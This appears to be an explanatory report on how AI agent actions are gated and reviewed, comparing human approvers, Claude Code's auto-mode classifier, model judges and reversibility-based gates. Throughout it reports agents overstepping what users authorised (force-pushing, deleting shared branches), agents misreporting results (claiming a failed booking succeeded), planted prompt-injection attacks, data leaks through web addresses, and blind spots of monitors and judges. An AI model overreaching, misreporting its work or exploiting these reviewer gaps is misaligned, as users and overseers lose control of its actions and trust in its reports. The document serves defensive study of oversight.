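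People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this decline comes from comparing different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline.

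The testers were not working on their own systems, so they had nothing to lose. A developer who sees a command that would delete their employer's database has a much stronger reason to stop. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Harmful requests from real agents can look ordinary, as the request to delete old branches did. It is therefore hard to say whether people would catch more or less than 13.6% in everyday work.

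Anthropic also used the results to justify a product change, publishing them in the article that announced auto mode would become the default. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge whether they happened to suit the classifier. It also gives no false-alarm rates for the experiment, and a gate that refused every request would have caught 100% of the dangerous commands. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss easily. If real developers caught such commands at four times the testers' rate, they would catch 54%, far below the classifier's 89%.

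People did better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

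Several features of the study made reviewing easier. It took about 11 minutes on average, the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Participants seem to have approved some actions because they liked them. In the group asked to approve each action individually, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling. A low blocking rate can therefore reflect a different view of what counts as harm, as well as inattention.

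### What does a second reviewer add?

In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Together, the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) if either could block one, compared with 89% for the classifier alone.

If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They probably did worse because some commands were hard for both to recognize. But even 16 would have raised the total only to 90.5%, because the testers caught so little overall. A second reviewer who caught half of the classifier's misses would have raised it to 94.5%. A developer choosing a second reviewer therefore needs to know how many of the first reviewer's misses it catches, because its overall catch rate is a poor substitute for that number.

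The testers apparently judged the commands without seeing the classifier's result. A person who knows a classifier has cleared a command may check less closely, as the prescribers did when their software gave no warning, and could add even less to what the classifier catches.

Who has the final say matters even more. If the classifier can only pass suspicious commands to a person, who may approve them, a command is stopped only when the classifier flags it and the person rejects it. That happened for 137 commands, or 13%. People would presumably look harder at a command that the classifier had flagged, so the real figure should be higher.

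Yan tested an arrangement like this with one group of participants. A model let 8 of the 18 actions run and referred the other 10 to the participant. Those 10 included all seven overreaching actions, but participants approved 46% of the prompts for those seven. Refusing all 10 would have stopped all seven, along with three actions the task required. Participants in this group blocked 54% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for those who reviewed all 18 actions. Fewer prompts didn't make people noticeably more careful, at least in a session this short.

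### Commands, plans and finished work

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions users catch. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Users probably reject many plans because they want a different approach, not because the plans are dangerous.

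The gap suggests that people engage more with plans than with command prompts. A plan covers many steps at once and arrives before the user has waited for any work, while a command prompt often doesn't show what the command will affect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compared approval designs, found that plans and previews of file changes gave users the most information. Most prompts in commercial products showed a raw command on a single line.

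*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). One prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but allows whatever code the file contains to run.

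But a plan can be too vague to reveal a misunderstanding. If the agent that deleted the shared branches had proposed to "delete old branches", the user would probably have agreed, because that was what they had asked for. A list of related effects, such as the branches to be deleted, may therefore be the most useful thing to review, because it is more specific than a plan and easier to judge than a series of commands. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) also wanted something in between, with checkpoints during a task. One said that having to check every step would be a reason to do the work themselves.

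A clearer display can make reviewing faster without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, a participant believed the agent's log when it said three items had been added to a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two. The last study tested a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A study this small could easily miss a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason not to judge an interface by how sure its users feel.

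People also miss errors when they review finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes wrong but still able to pass the automatic checks. Participants missed 43 of the 71 hidden defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. About a third of the tasks had a hidden defect, so rarity can't explain the misses.

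Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They caught 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. The improvement is consistent with the finding that feedback helps people search for rare targets, though practice may account for some of it. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Alertness may therefore fade quickly after a visible failure, though 11 tasks are too few to show how quickly.

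### What users do outside experiments

Many commands run without a person reviewing them first. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. A miss rate measured on permission prompts excludes these actions.

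Users give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's February 2026 study, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after about 750 sessions. The share of work steps they interrupted also rose, from about 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

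Interrupting an agent can work during a long series of edits, because the user can stop it halfway and restore the files. It is much less useful against a deletion that takes a second. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how much harm people prevent. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

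Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged them for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

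These percentages don't show how risky each mode is, because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, including 63 that did serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all the harmful ones. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally dangerous.

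Users also chose which mode to work in. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure by hand, so manual sessions may include more work that can go badly wrong. People who chose auto mode may also have been more willing to take risks, which would bias the comparison in the other direction. A fair comparison would assign similar tasks to each mode at random and count the harm in every session.

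### Do stable revert rates show sound review?

Companies rarely know how many bad changes their reviewers miss, so they may look at how often they reverse changes after accepting them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The share that the company merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes stayed about the same.

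Human review became much thinner over this period. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. The number of pull requests also roughly tripled, so the number without human review grew about ninefold.

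The revert rate may have stayed stable because the human reviews the company lost hadn't been catching much, or because the AI reviewers caught the same faults. The human reviews that remained weren't obviously careless. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

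Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault and decide that removing the change is the best response. If fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer faults. Developers may also write a fix instead, especially if an agent can write it quickly. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones, but they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is some evidence against a surge of new faults. They conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but they don't rule out slower damage, since reverts miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems.

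This was one company unusually committed to AI, and it is less clear how far human review has declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

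Revert rates are an especially poor guide to irreversible errors. If a faulty script deletes customer records, a developer can revert the script in minutes, and the company will count one revert whether or not anyone can recover the records.

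## Can one model review another model's actions?

A model can examine every action an agent requests without getting tired. In Anthropic's comparison with human testers, the model's refusal rate stayed flat as sessions went on. Model review is also cheap. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such reviewer cost about 2 cents per programming task and took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision. Developers can also run a model reviewer on thousands of saved actions, measure its mistakes, change its instructions and run it again.

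The same consistency has a drawback, because a gap in a widely used model affects every session that relies on it, while a tired developer's lapse affects only one. Auto mode in Claude Code is a useful example because Anthropic has published its design and error rates. The details below are from March 2026.

### How auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic divides tool calls into three tiers, so that auto mode's classifier spends its time on actions that could do real damage:

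- Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run immediately. So do specific commands that the user has chosen to allow. Broader permissions, such as one for any shell command, stop applying in auto mode.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because version control lets the user inspect and reverse them.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere.

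The classifier works in two stages. In the fast first stage, it gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, and it is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass this stage and run. If the classifier flags an action, it reviews the same information in a slower second stage, reasoning step by step before it decides.

The session continues after a block. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and returns control to the user, or ends the session if no user is present. Without this limit, an agent could keep revising a refused request and might eventually get it through. Enforcing the limit requires no judgement from a model, so the agent can't argue its way past it.

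### What the classifier doesn't see

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic wanted it to judge only what the agent did. An agent might describe a deletion as safe because the user had "implicitly approved" it, and a reviewer that read this might accept the claim.

Anthropic also withholds tool output from the reviewer, because an attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file for any model that reads it. The agent still has to read this material, so a separate filter scans it first and adds a warning if it finds what looks like an attack.

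Hiding the agent's explanations and tool outputs makes some actions harder for the classifier to judge. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent asks to delete a job with a particular number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. But when Anthropic included explanations and tool outputs, the classifier did worse on a set of real dangerous actions. When Anthropic showed it only the tool calls, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

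### How often was the classifier wrong?

Anthropic tested the classifier on its employees' ordinary work, on invented attempts to leak data, and on real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized.

| Test | After the fast stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
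| Misses on 1,000 invented data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage reviews only actions that the fast stage has flagged, so it can't catch any that the fast stage missed. It lowers the false-alarm rate when it releases harmless actions and raises the miss rate when it releases overeager ones. In these tests, it released about 95% of the flagged harmless actions and about 11% of the flagged overeager ones.

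Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common harmful actions are and how much damage they do. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. Over 100,000 actions, the slower stage would prevent about 8,100 false alarms and let through about 10 more harmful actions, or one for every 780 false alarms it prevented. A false alarm usually makes the agent retry once, so the trade is worthwhile if the harmful actions are mostly bad edits that someone can reverse. If each harmful action destroyed $500,000 worth of data, the trade would be worthwhile only if preventing a false alarm were worth more than $600.

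The 17% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 52 actions. About nine were missed, which is consistent with a true miss rate from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% figure can't be a simple count, because 6.6% of 52 is 3.4 actions. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

The 52 cases may also make the classifier look better than it is. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used its set of overeager actions to tune the fast stage and compare versions of the classifier's input. A design that does best on a small set of cases was probably somewhat lucky on them, an effect called the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

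### Recognizing danger but misreading consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but read too much consent into the user's words. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the shared server. The user hadn't mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

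A similar problem arises when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's request would normally be, so everything it does can look authorized. Auto mode therefore also runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the work, while the user's original request is still visible.

A better model might not remove these errors entirely, because people also disagree about consent. For *Task Success Is Not Enough*, three people judged whether an agent had permission to make each of 106 changes in simulated office tasks. In 28 cases, there was no clear majority for yes or no. If the user's words don't settle the question, even a very capable reviewer has to ask the user. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic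 had.

### Judging what a command does

A reviewer that sees only a command's text can also misjudge it, because the text doesn't always show what the command will do. Wu and colleagues give the example of "make clean", which runs whatever clean-up instructions a project's files contain. It might delete temporary files in one project, and the source code and its whole history in another.

Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated container before reviewing it. Software records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and whether it tried to use the network. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the container keeps the changes; otherwise, the software restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

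The researchers compared Caper with other systems on 682 programming tasks in which an agent could cause harm by doing what the user asked in the obvious way or by following a planted instruction. They also wrote 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks for secretly destroys a file, and paired each with a harmless "twin" with the same request and command. One of the other systems, CARE, applies fixed rules to the text of a command and sends unclear cases to a model.

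| System | Harm on the 682 tasks | Harm on the 102 hidden-damage tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 19.7% | 71.6% | not applicable |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

These results reflect auto mode's design more than Anthropic's models, because Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and reviewing model.

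Caper's advantage came from showing the reviewer each command's actual effects, not from making it stricter. This let the reviewer distinguish harmful tools from harmless ones. Without the report of effects, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Asking it to predict the effects reduced harm to 3.9%, but it still blocked the same share of the twins.

The 102 hidden-damage tasks probably favour Caper, because its developers wrote them and each one damages a file, which Caper can observe. The method also requires an environment where commands can be undone. Wu and colleagues disabled the containers' network access because they couldn't take back anything a command sent out. A reviewer can't safely test a payment or an email by sending it first.

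### Model judges of finished work

Developers also use models to judge whether an agent has completed its task. Claude Code has a goal feature in which a separate model decides whether the agent should continue. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), this model doesn't run commands or read files, so it relies on what the agent has shown in the conversation. A goal such as "all tests in test/auth pass" works because the test results appear in the conversation. An agent could satisfy "Finish the project" merely by claiming that the project is finished.

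Model judges can give too much credit to failed attempts that sound successful. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated customer-service tasks in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, acted as both the agent and the judge. A check of the final database after each attempt showed that 52 of the 62 attempts had failed.

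With a general scoring guide, the judge passed 9 of the 52 failed attempts. In one of them, the booking system had returned an error because the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. Quinn and colleagues then had the model revise the guide using attempts labeled with their outcomes. The new guide had more specific criteria, such as whether the tools ran without errors. With it, the judge passed 6 of the failed attempts. When they instead added four worked examples to the general guide, the judge passed 17.

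The fall from 9 to 6 is a third, not roughly half as Quinn and colleagues describe it, and a difference of three attempts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.248). On a simulated shopping benchmark, the revised guide reduced the number of failures passed only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

The judge was also poor at recognizing success. With either guide, it passed only 2 of the 10 customer-service attempts that had worked. So although its miss rate with the general guide was only 17%, 9 of the 11 attempts it passed had failed. To judge how far to trust a pass, a developer needs to know the miss rate, how often the agent fails, and how often the judge passes successful work. A larger model would probably do better.

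### Should fixed rules have the final word?

A fixed rule is less flexible than a model, but an agent can't persuade it. Wahi (2026) argues in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that no model should be able to approve something a fixed rule rejects. A model could still reject work that passes the rule.

Wahi bases this on several months of running systems in which one model repeatedly rewrote an AI system's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. In one case, the rewritten instructions told an agent to fill its explanations with terms that the model judge favoured. The judge then accepted 80.0% of the explanations, up from 23.1%, but the agent was no better at finding faults in contracts.

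Revising the judge's instructions didn't solve the problem. Wahi compared a judge's ratings of 54 software projects with reference scores, most of which came from a model he had adjusted to match human reviewers. Four rewrites of the scoring guide reduced exact agreement from 46.3% to 42.6%. Agreement rose to 51.9% when he made the judge write its reasons before its score, but that is three more projects than at the start, which is weak evidence that the change helped.

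In about 50 rounds of rewriting, Wahi's fixed checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six had lowered the pass rate, and three would have told the agent to read files or run commands. Some of these checks ran before the model reviewer saw the change, so the count doesn't show that fixed rules are more reliable than a model reviewer. The pass rate also depended partly on model judges, so a judge's mistake could cause a wrong reversal.

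One of the 13 events was arguably also a failure of a fixed rule. A rewrite replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder, so the judge stopped producing usable scores. The software filled in a 3 for each missing score. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the software accepted the broken version. Wahi lists this among the rejections but writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it.

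Fixed rules also can't cover every judgement. Wahi describes a judge that treated a stray semicolon as more important than an illegal three-year contract term, and he knows of no mechanical fix for that kind of error.

Fixed rules work best when software can check the condition exactly, such as whether a command would delete a particular database. Auto mode has more than twenty rules about what to block, but they are instructions interpreted by the classifier, which can allow an action if the user appears to have asked for it. A fixed ban on force-pushing would have stopped the agent in the pull-request example, whatever the user seemed to have agreed to, but it would also block force-pushes that users wanted.

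### Why reviewers' miss rates can't be multiplied

For any two reviewers, A and B,

chance both miss = chance A misses × chance B misses when A has missed

Multiplying two reviewers' miss rates gives the chance that both miss an action only if the second reviewer is as reliable on the actions the first missed as on the others. If both have the same miss rate m and their errors have a correlation of r, the chance that both miss is m² + r × m × (1 − m). With m at 10% and r at 0.56, that chance is 6%, compared with 1% from multiplying the rates.

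The value 0.56 comes from an experiment in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers in 400 cases, and each was wrong about 8% of the time. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times as often as if their errors had been independent. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, another model was also wrong 72% of the time, 2.5 times as often as if the errors had been independent.

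*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as judges also overrated weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake.

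Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

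effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 2.6.

These studies tested answers to questions, not decisions about harmful actions, so the correlations may differ for an approval gate. Errors in the answer keys could also exaggerate the correlations, because good judges would all be marked wrong on the same questions. When Hossain and colleagues altered up to 10% of the answers in the key, the correlation barely changed, but they reported this only for a group of weaker models. Errors in the key could matter more for models that are wrong only 8% of the time.

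Choosing a second reviewer from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 between three of Google's. The correlation between leading models and small open models was 0.07, but the small models chose the better answer only about two-thirds of the time. A small model with a veto over an agent's actions might well block many harmless ones.

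People's errors may be less alike than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But this doesn't show how much a person's errors overlap with a model's, and in Anthropic's experiment people caught few of the commands that the classifier had missed. Giving the second reviewer different information may help more than choosing a different kind of reviewer. Two reviewers who read only "make clean" can both miss a deletion that a reviewer who sees the list of deleted files might catch.

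## Which actions should wait for approval?

Human and model reviewers both miss some harmful actions, and people seem to look less closely as approval requests add up. A gate is therefore most useful if it holds only the actions that most need a second look. It can sort actions by whether anyone can reverse them, how far their effects could spread, whether the agent has the authority to take them, and how severe the harm would be.

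An approval gate that relied on a single criterion would make obvious mistakes. If it considered only reversibility, it would let an agent read a colleague's private messages without permission, because reading changes nothing. It would also hold up a harmless thank-you note to a supplier, because the note can't be unsent.

It makes sense to check authority first, because a gate can refuse unauthorized actions without asking a person. For the remaining actions, it matters whether the damage could be repaired later, and the threshold for requiring approval can depend partly on how severe the damage could be and how far it could spread. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of an agent that needs approval to delete a database or to make a payment above a set amount.

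People can also grant authority in advance. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software from Amazon that runs agents under such grants. A person lists the servers an agent may send code to without further review, although nobody can recall the code once it is sent. This avoids many approval requests, but the agent could still send a password to an approved server. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that approving a server doesn't make every disclosure to it acceptable.

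### Five tool calls, from R0 to R4

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes by what it would take to recover from them. The table applies their definitions to five calls an office agent might make.

| Class | Example | Reason | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Read a folder of invoices | Nothing outside the agent changes | Run |
| R1, restorable | Edit a private spreadsheet after saving a copy | The agent can put the old version back, and no outsider has seen the new one | Run, then notify |
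| R2, compensable | Book a hotel room with a $20 cancellation fee | Cancelling gives an acceptable result at a known cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Remove a colleague's access to the payroll system | An administrator has to restore the access | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Email the customer list to a supplier | Nobody can make the supplier forget it | Never run without explicit authorization |

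The software that Waghmare and Sufi tested has a simpler default. It asks a person to approve every R2, R3 or R4 call and handles R0 and R1 calls according to the permissions the user has already set.

Zhai and colleagues use a similar four-class scheme with no equivalent of R3. The payroll call would probably count as reversible in their scheme, because an exact inverse exists. R3 also depends on who can carry out the inverse. If an agent locks a colleague out on a Friday evening, the lockout may last until an administrator can undo it on Monday.

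Small changes to a call can move it into another class. If the software fails to save a copy of the spreadsheet, for example, the edit no longer belongs in R1. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier therefore checks a call's arguments, the values the agent supplies, such as a file name or an amount. Each tool starts in the class of its broadest effect, and a rule can lower the class only if the arguments match a narrowly defined safe form. Checking that the arguments contain no dangerous words would not be enough, because a database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, can still run a function that changes something.

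If a call has several effects, the least recoverable one determines its class. The classes assume that the tool works as requested, so they don't protect against a faulty tool.

### Why unknown actions get the strictest class

Waghmare and Sufi's classifier puts any call it doesn't recognize in R4. An unnecessary prompt takes a little of someone's time, but a wrongly allowed call might permanently destroy data, so under the expected-loss rule even a small chance of permanent harm can justify asking for approval.

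The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, also treats tools as risky by default. Agents reach tools through programs called servers, and a server's developer can attach four hints to each tool: whether it only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with outside systems. If a tool has no hints, the standard assumes that it makes destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with outside systems. But according to Model Context Protocol (2026), many servers come without hints, and the applications that run agents vary in how strictly they follow these defaults.

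L3M applies the same principle to the parts of a computer system that a tool can touch. If nobody has recorded whether a kind of effect is reversible, the software treats it as irreversible. A tool's author can declare the tool less reversible than the software has calculated, but if the author declares it more reversible, the whole system won't start.

A strict default can produce many prompts. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, and under their default settings 172 of them would need approval. Without labels, all 536 would need it. Most of the extra prompts would be for read-only tools, which agents tend to use often. A strict default is therefore practical only if someone labels the common tools before users get tired of the prompts and turn the gate off.

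### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi drafted their registry of labels with help from AI. It puts 333 of the 536 tools in R0, 115 in R4 and 88 in the three classes between. R4 therefore contains 57% of the 203 tools that can change something. The labels describe each tool's broadest capability, so these figures don't conflict with Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of agents' actual calls were irreversible.

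Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of the ratings (51%) matched the registry, while 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The last column of the table counts the tools whose new rating would change whether the default gate requires approval.

| Registry class | Tools | Rated in review | Same class | Approval decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 34 | 28 | 6 |
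| R1 | 31 | 31 | 1 | 30 |
| R2 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| R3 | 39 | 33 | 11 | 0 |
| R4 | 115 | 34 | 30 | 2 |
| Total | 536 | 148 | 75 | 38 |

The 51% figure understates the registry's consistency because the review covered every tool in R1 and R2, where the two sets of ratings disagreed most, but only a tenth of those in R0. If the agreement rate in each class held for all its tools, the two sets of ratings would match for about 74% of the registry.

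The disagreement over R1 matters more. Sufi moved 30 of the 31 tools in R1 into a class that requires approval. Without R1, the default gate would require approval for every tool except those that change nothing. A much simpler rule that requires approval before any write would do the same.

The review can't show which ratings are right. Sufi is one of the paper's two authors, and for 139 of the 148 tools he approved an AI's proposed ratings in batches. At least one proposal wrongly put a browser search tool in R0, overlooking an option that saves the results to a file. Many of the differences arose because the definitions were unclear, for example about whether to count the chance that an outsider sees a change. Until these are clarified, two careful people could give the same tool different classes.

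### What the gate would have stopped

Waghmare and Sufi checked which calls the gate would have required approval for in 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About half the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in material the agent reads. The rest came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service.

The planted attack succeeded in 47 of the runs. The researchers could link 29 of these to a particular action, so they evaluated the gate on those 29. They also counted approval points, meaning calls where the gate would have required approval, in 1,209 harmless runs.

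| Rule | Harmful actions held, out of 29 | Approval points in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about any write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility gate | 29 | 1,904 |
| Reversibility gate, with web visits treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The reversibility gate held all 29 harmful actions with only nine more approval points than the simple write rule. But as the last row shows, its whole advantage depends on how it treats visits to web pages. A visit looks like a read, but the address an agent requests can carry private data to whoever runs the site. The gate therefore tracks whether the agent has read any data during the session. Once it has, a call that could send information out moves to R4 unless a person has approved the destination. The write rule could presumably hold the same 11 actions if it treated web visits this way, so we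 can't tell much from this result about whether five classes work better than two.

All 11 extra actions came from AgentDojo's simulated office chat, so the advantage may not appear in other kinds of work. The researchers also had to assign classes to the benchmarks' 106 tools by hand, because the registry didn't include them.

The replay does not support the idea that reversibility classes reduce the number of prompts. The gate would have required approval for 22% of all calls in the harmless runs. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent succeeded, the gate would have interrupted 651 at least once. Saving a copy before suitable file edits, so that they counted as R1, would have removed only one approval point from the harmless runs.

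Holding a harmful action prevents it only if someone then refuses it. Testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, users would stop about four of the 29 harmful actions, or two or three with the write rule.

### POLAR: searching for a way back first

POLAR, built by Kang and colleagues, searches for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed action, rather than relying on a fixed class for each tool. The search starts from the current state of the system, and POLAR blocks the action if it can't find a good enough sequence.

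The search depends on entries that a person writes beforehand for every tool that changes something. An entry can state that another tool reverses the action exactly, that the action is reversible only under some condition, or that another tool compensates for it at a loss. It can also state that the action permanently uses something up or affects outside parties. When an agent proposes a call, POLAR combines the relevant entries into an undo sequence and checks their conditions against the current database. Every step gets a score between 0 and 1. For a step that only compensates,

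score = w × (1 − loss)

where w is the person's confidence in the entry. Suppose w is 0.9. A cancellation with a loss of 0.05 scores 0.855, which is above the required 0.80, but one with a loss of 0.2 scores 0.72, so POLAR would block the booking it was meant to undo. Actions that use something up or affect outsiders score 0.

POLAR doesn't run the undo sequence or simulate the system after the action, so a passing score is only a prediction that recovery would work.

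Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The table shows how much adding POLAR changed the average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Nemotron 9B | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
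| gpt-oss-120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

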